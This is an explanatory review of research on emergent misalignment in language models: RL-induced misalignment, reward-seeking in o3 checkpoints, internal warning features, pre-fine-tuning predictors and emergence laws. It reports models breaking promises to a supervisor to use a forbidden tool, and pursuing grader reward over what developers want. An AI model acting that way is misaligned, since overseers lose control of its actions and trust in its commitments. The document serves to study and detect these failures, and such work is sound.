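Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its outputs instead of giving it answers to imitate, can also produce emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for bad answers in narrow domains, and the model became more misaligned as training went on.

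A model can also become misaligned when nobody intends to reward bad answers, by learning to pursue whatever its grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this in four checkpoints from a run that trained o3's capabilities, without safety training. Behaviour alone cannot reveal reward-seeking when the grader rewards what the developers want, so they fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint on invented documents in which the grader rewards something different from what the developers want.

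In one experiment, one copy of the model received documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and another copy received documents stating the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, although breaking the promise would let it complete its task. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

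| What the documents say the grader rewards | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | 40 per cent | 87 per cent |
| Honesty | 24 per cent | 9 per cent |

Their main measure is the difference in log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). Here the difference is about 0.7 at the early checkpoint and 4.2 at the late one. This means that believing that the grader rewards finishing the task doubles the odds of breaking the promise early in training and multiplies them by about 68 late in training. The late checkpoint broke the promise about as often before reading any documents as it did after reading that the grader rewards finishing the task. Most of its difference therefore comes from becoming honest when it believes that the grader rewards honesty.

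The researchers measured harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, in 14 sets of tasks at all four checkpoints. The model increasingly followed the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. Its preferences among the other three changed comparatively little, so it was not simply becoming more responsive to any authority. The preference for the grader rose clearly in some sets of tasks, but the increase was small or uncertain in others.

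This trend looks gradual, but four checkpoints are too few to rule out a jump between two of them. The promise experiment compared only the first and last checkpoints, so it cannot show whether the change was gradual. The trend might also have arisen because later checkpoints absorbed the documents better, but Højmark and colleagues examined this and several other explanations and found that none adequately accounted for it.

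### Warning signs inside the model

Since 2022, researchers have hoped that changes inside a model could warn of a dangerous ability or trait before it affects behaviour. Most of the supporting evidence is retrospective, including the progress measures for modular addition and the local learning coefficient.

The "toxic persona" feature that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-4o comes closer to a warning, because it sometimes predicted that a training procedure would cause misalignment before the researchers' test of sampled answers showed any. They found it by using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare the model before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, then testing which of the strengthened features affected misalignment. Adding the feature made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models made them behave better.

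They selected the feature by studying models that were already misaligned, but anyone could now track it in a new training run. To show that it adds information beyond behavioural tests, they would need to compare it with a sensitive one. If one answer in 500 is harmful, sampling one answer to each of their 44 test prompts would produce a harmful answer only about 8 per cent of the time. Log-probabilities like those Betley and colleagues measured might reveal the problem as early as the feature does.

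A warning sign found in one kind of training may also fail in another. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared the directions in activation space associated with misalignment in differently trained copies of OLMo. The average cosine similarity was 0.77 between the directions from medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those from medical advice and insecure code. Ablating the insecure-code direction in the model trained on medical advice made that model more misaligned.

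### Predictions before fine-tuning

Li and colleagues also tried to predict which questions would draw harmful answers after fine-tuning, using only the model's activations from before it. They averaged the activations for the training prompts and measured how far each test question was from that average. Questions closer to the average drew more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset.

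The correlation is probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers averaged the scores of up to 20 questions at a time and reported the best-performing layer in each case. Zhang and colleagues found that activations before fine-tuning explained 20 to 50 per cent of the variation in later alignment scores. They fitted their predictor to the fine-tuned model's scores on some questions and tested it on others, so it could not have been used before that model existed. Neither study predicts when misalignment will appear.

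Barez and colleagues describe other forecasts of harmful behaviour. Jones and colleagues (2025) took the highest probabilities of a harmful response in a small sample of queries and from them predicted the risk for up to a thousand times as many queries. In work by Abahana and colleagues (2026), a predictor of future reward hacking scored 0.82 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Emergence laws

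Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) forecast when larger models would begin to do better than chance on a task in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. Fine-tuning on the task lets weaker models succeed, and the more data is used, the weaker the model can be. The researchers measured how the point at which models begin to beat chance shifted with the amount of data, then extrapolated to a model that sees only a few examples in its prompt.

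They described performance with a flat line followed by a rising one:

performance = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

Here L is the model's pretraining loss, B is its performance at chance, A is the slope, and E is the loss at which improvement begins. E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E = k × (log D)^α + C

where k, α and C are fitted to the data. Suppose improvement begins at a loss of 2.2 with 10,000 examples, 2.1 with 1,000 and 2.0 with 100. With logarithms to base 10, this gives E = 1.8 + 0.1 × log D. A prompt with five examples then gives a prediction of about 1.87.

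The researchers fitted the law to checkpoints of a model with 3 billion parameters and tested it on models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four tasks, the predicted starting point was within 0.1 nats of the true one. They then removed the later checkpoints to see how early the prediction would have worked.

| Task | Compute needed for the ability, relative to the strongest model used to predict it |
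|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 4.3 times |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 3.9 times |
| Judging grammar (CoLA) | 2.3 times |
| Everyday reasoning (CommonsenseQA) | 1.9 times |

For mathematics, one prediction from an intermediate checkpoint missed the 0.1-nat target, although earlier and later ones met it.

The researchers left the larger models out of the fitting, but these models already existed and the researchers knew they could do the tasks. Leaving them out tests the method better than fitting a curve to all the results would, but it is not a forecast of an unknown outcome. Snell and colleagues did make one such forecast, that Llama 2 would start to solve a hard set of programming problems at about 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion). They could not check it because the largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion.

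An emergence law uses only models' performance after fine-tuning, not their internals. It is therefore an alternative to internal warning signs as well as an example of how to test them. An internal measure would have to give earlier or more reliable predictions than the law does to justify the extra work.

### Testing a warning in advance

In a convincing test, researchers would write down before training which internal measure they will use, what level counts as a warning, which behaviour it predicts and how soon that behaviour should follow. They would base these choices on earlier runs and keep them fixed for the new ones. The new runs should include different models and data, because the direction associated with misalignment can differ greatly between datasets.

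The test also needs runs in which nothing goes wrong, to show how often the measure gives false alarms. Suppose 10 of 200 fine-tuning runs produce a misaligned model, and the measure detects nine of them. A study of only those 10 models would report a 90 per cent success rate. But if the measure also gave a false alarm in 10 per cent of the other 190 runs, 19 of its 28 alarms would be false.

To establish that the internal sign came first, researchers would have to test behaviour as often as they measure that sign, using log-probabilities and brief fine-tuning as well as sampled answers. The warning would also have to come early enough for developers to respond. Barez and colleagues propose that developers choose an acceptable range for a measure before training and decide how they will respond if the measure leaves it. After responding, developers would check that the unwanted behaviour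 does not return. Barez and colleagues know of no published system that does all of this at scale.
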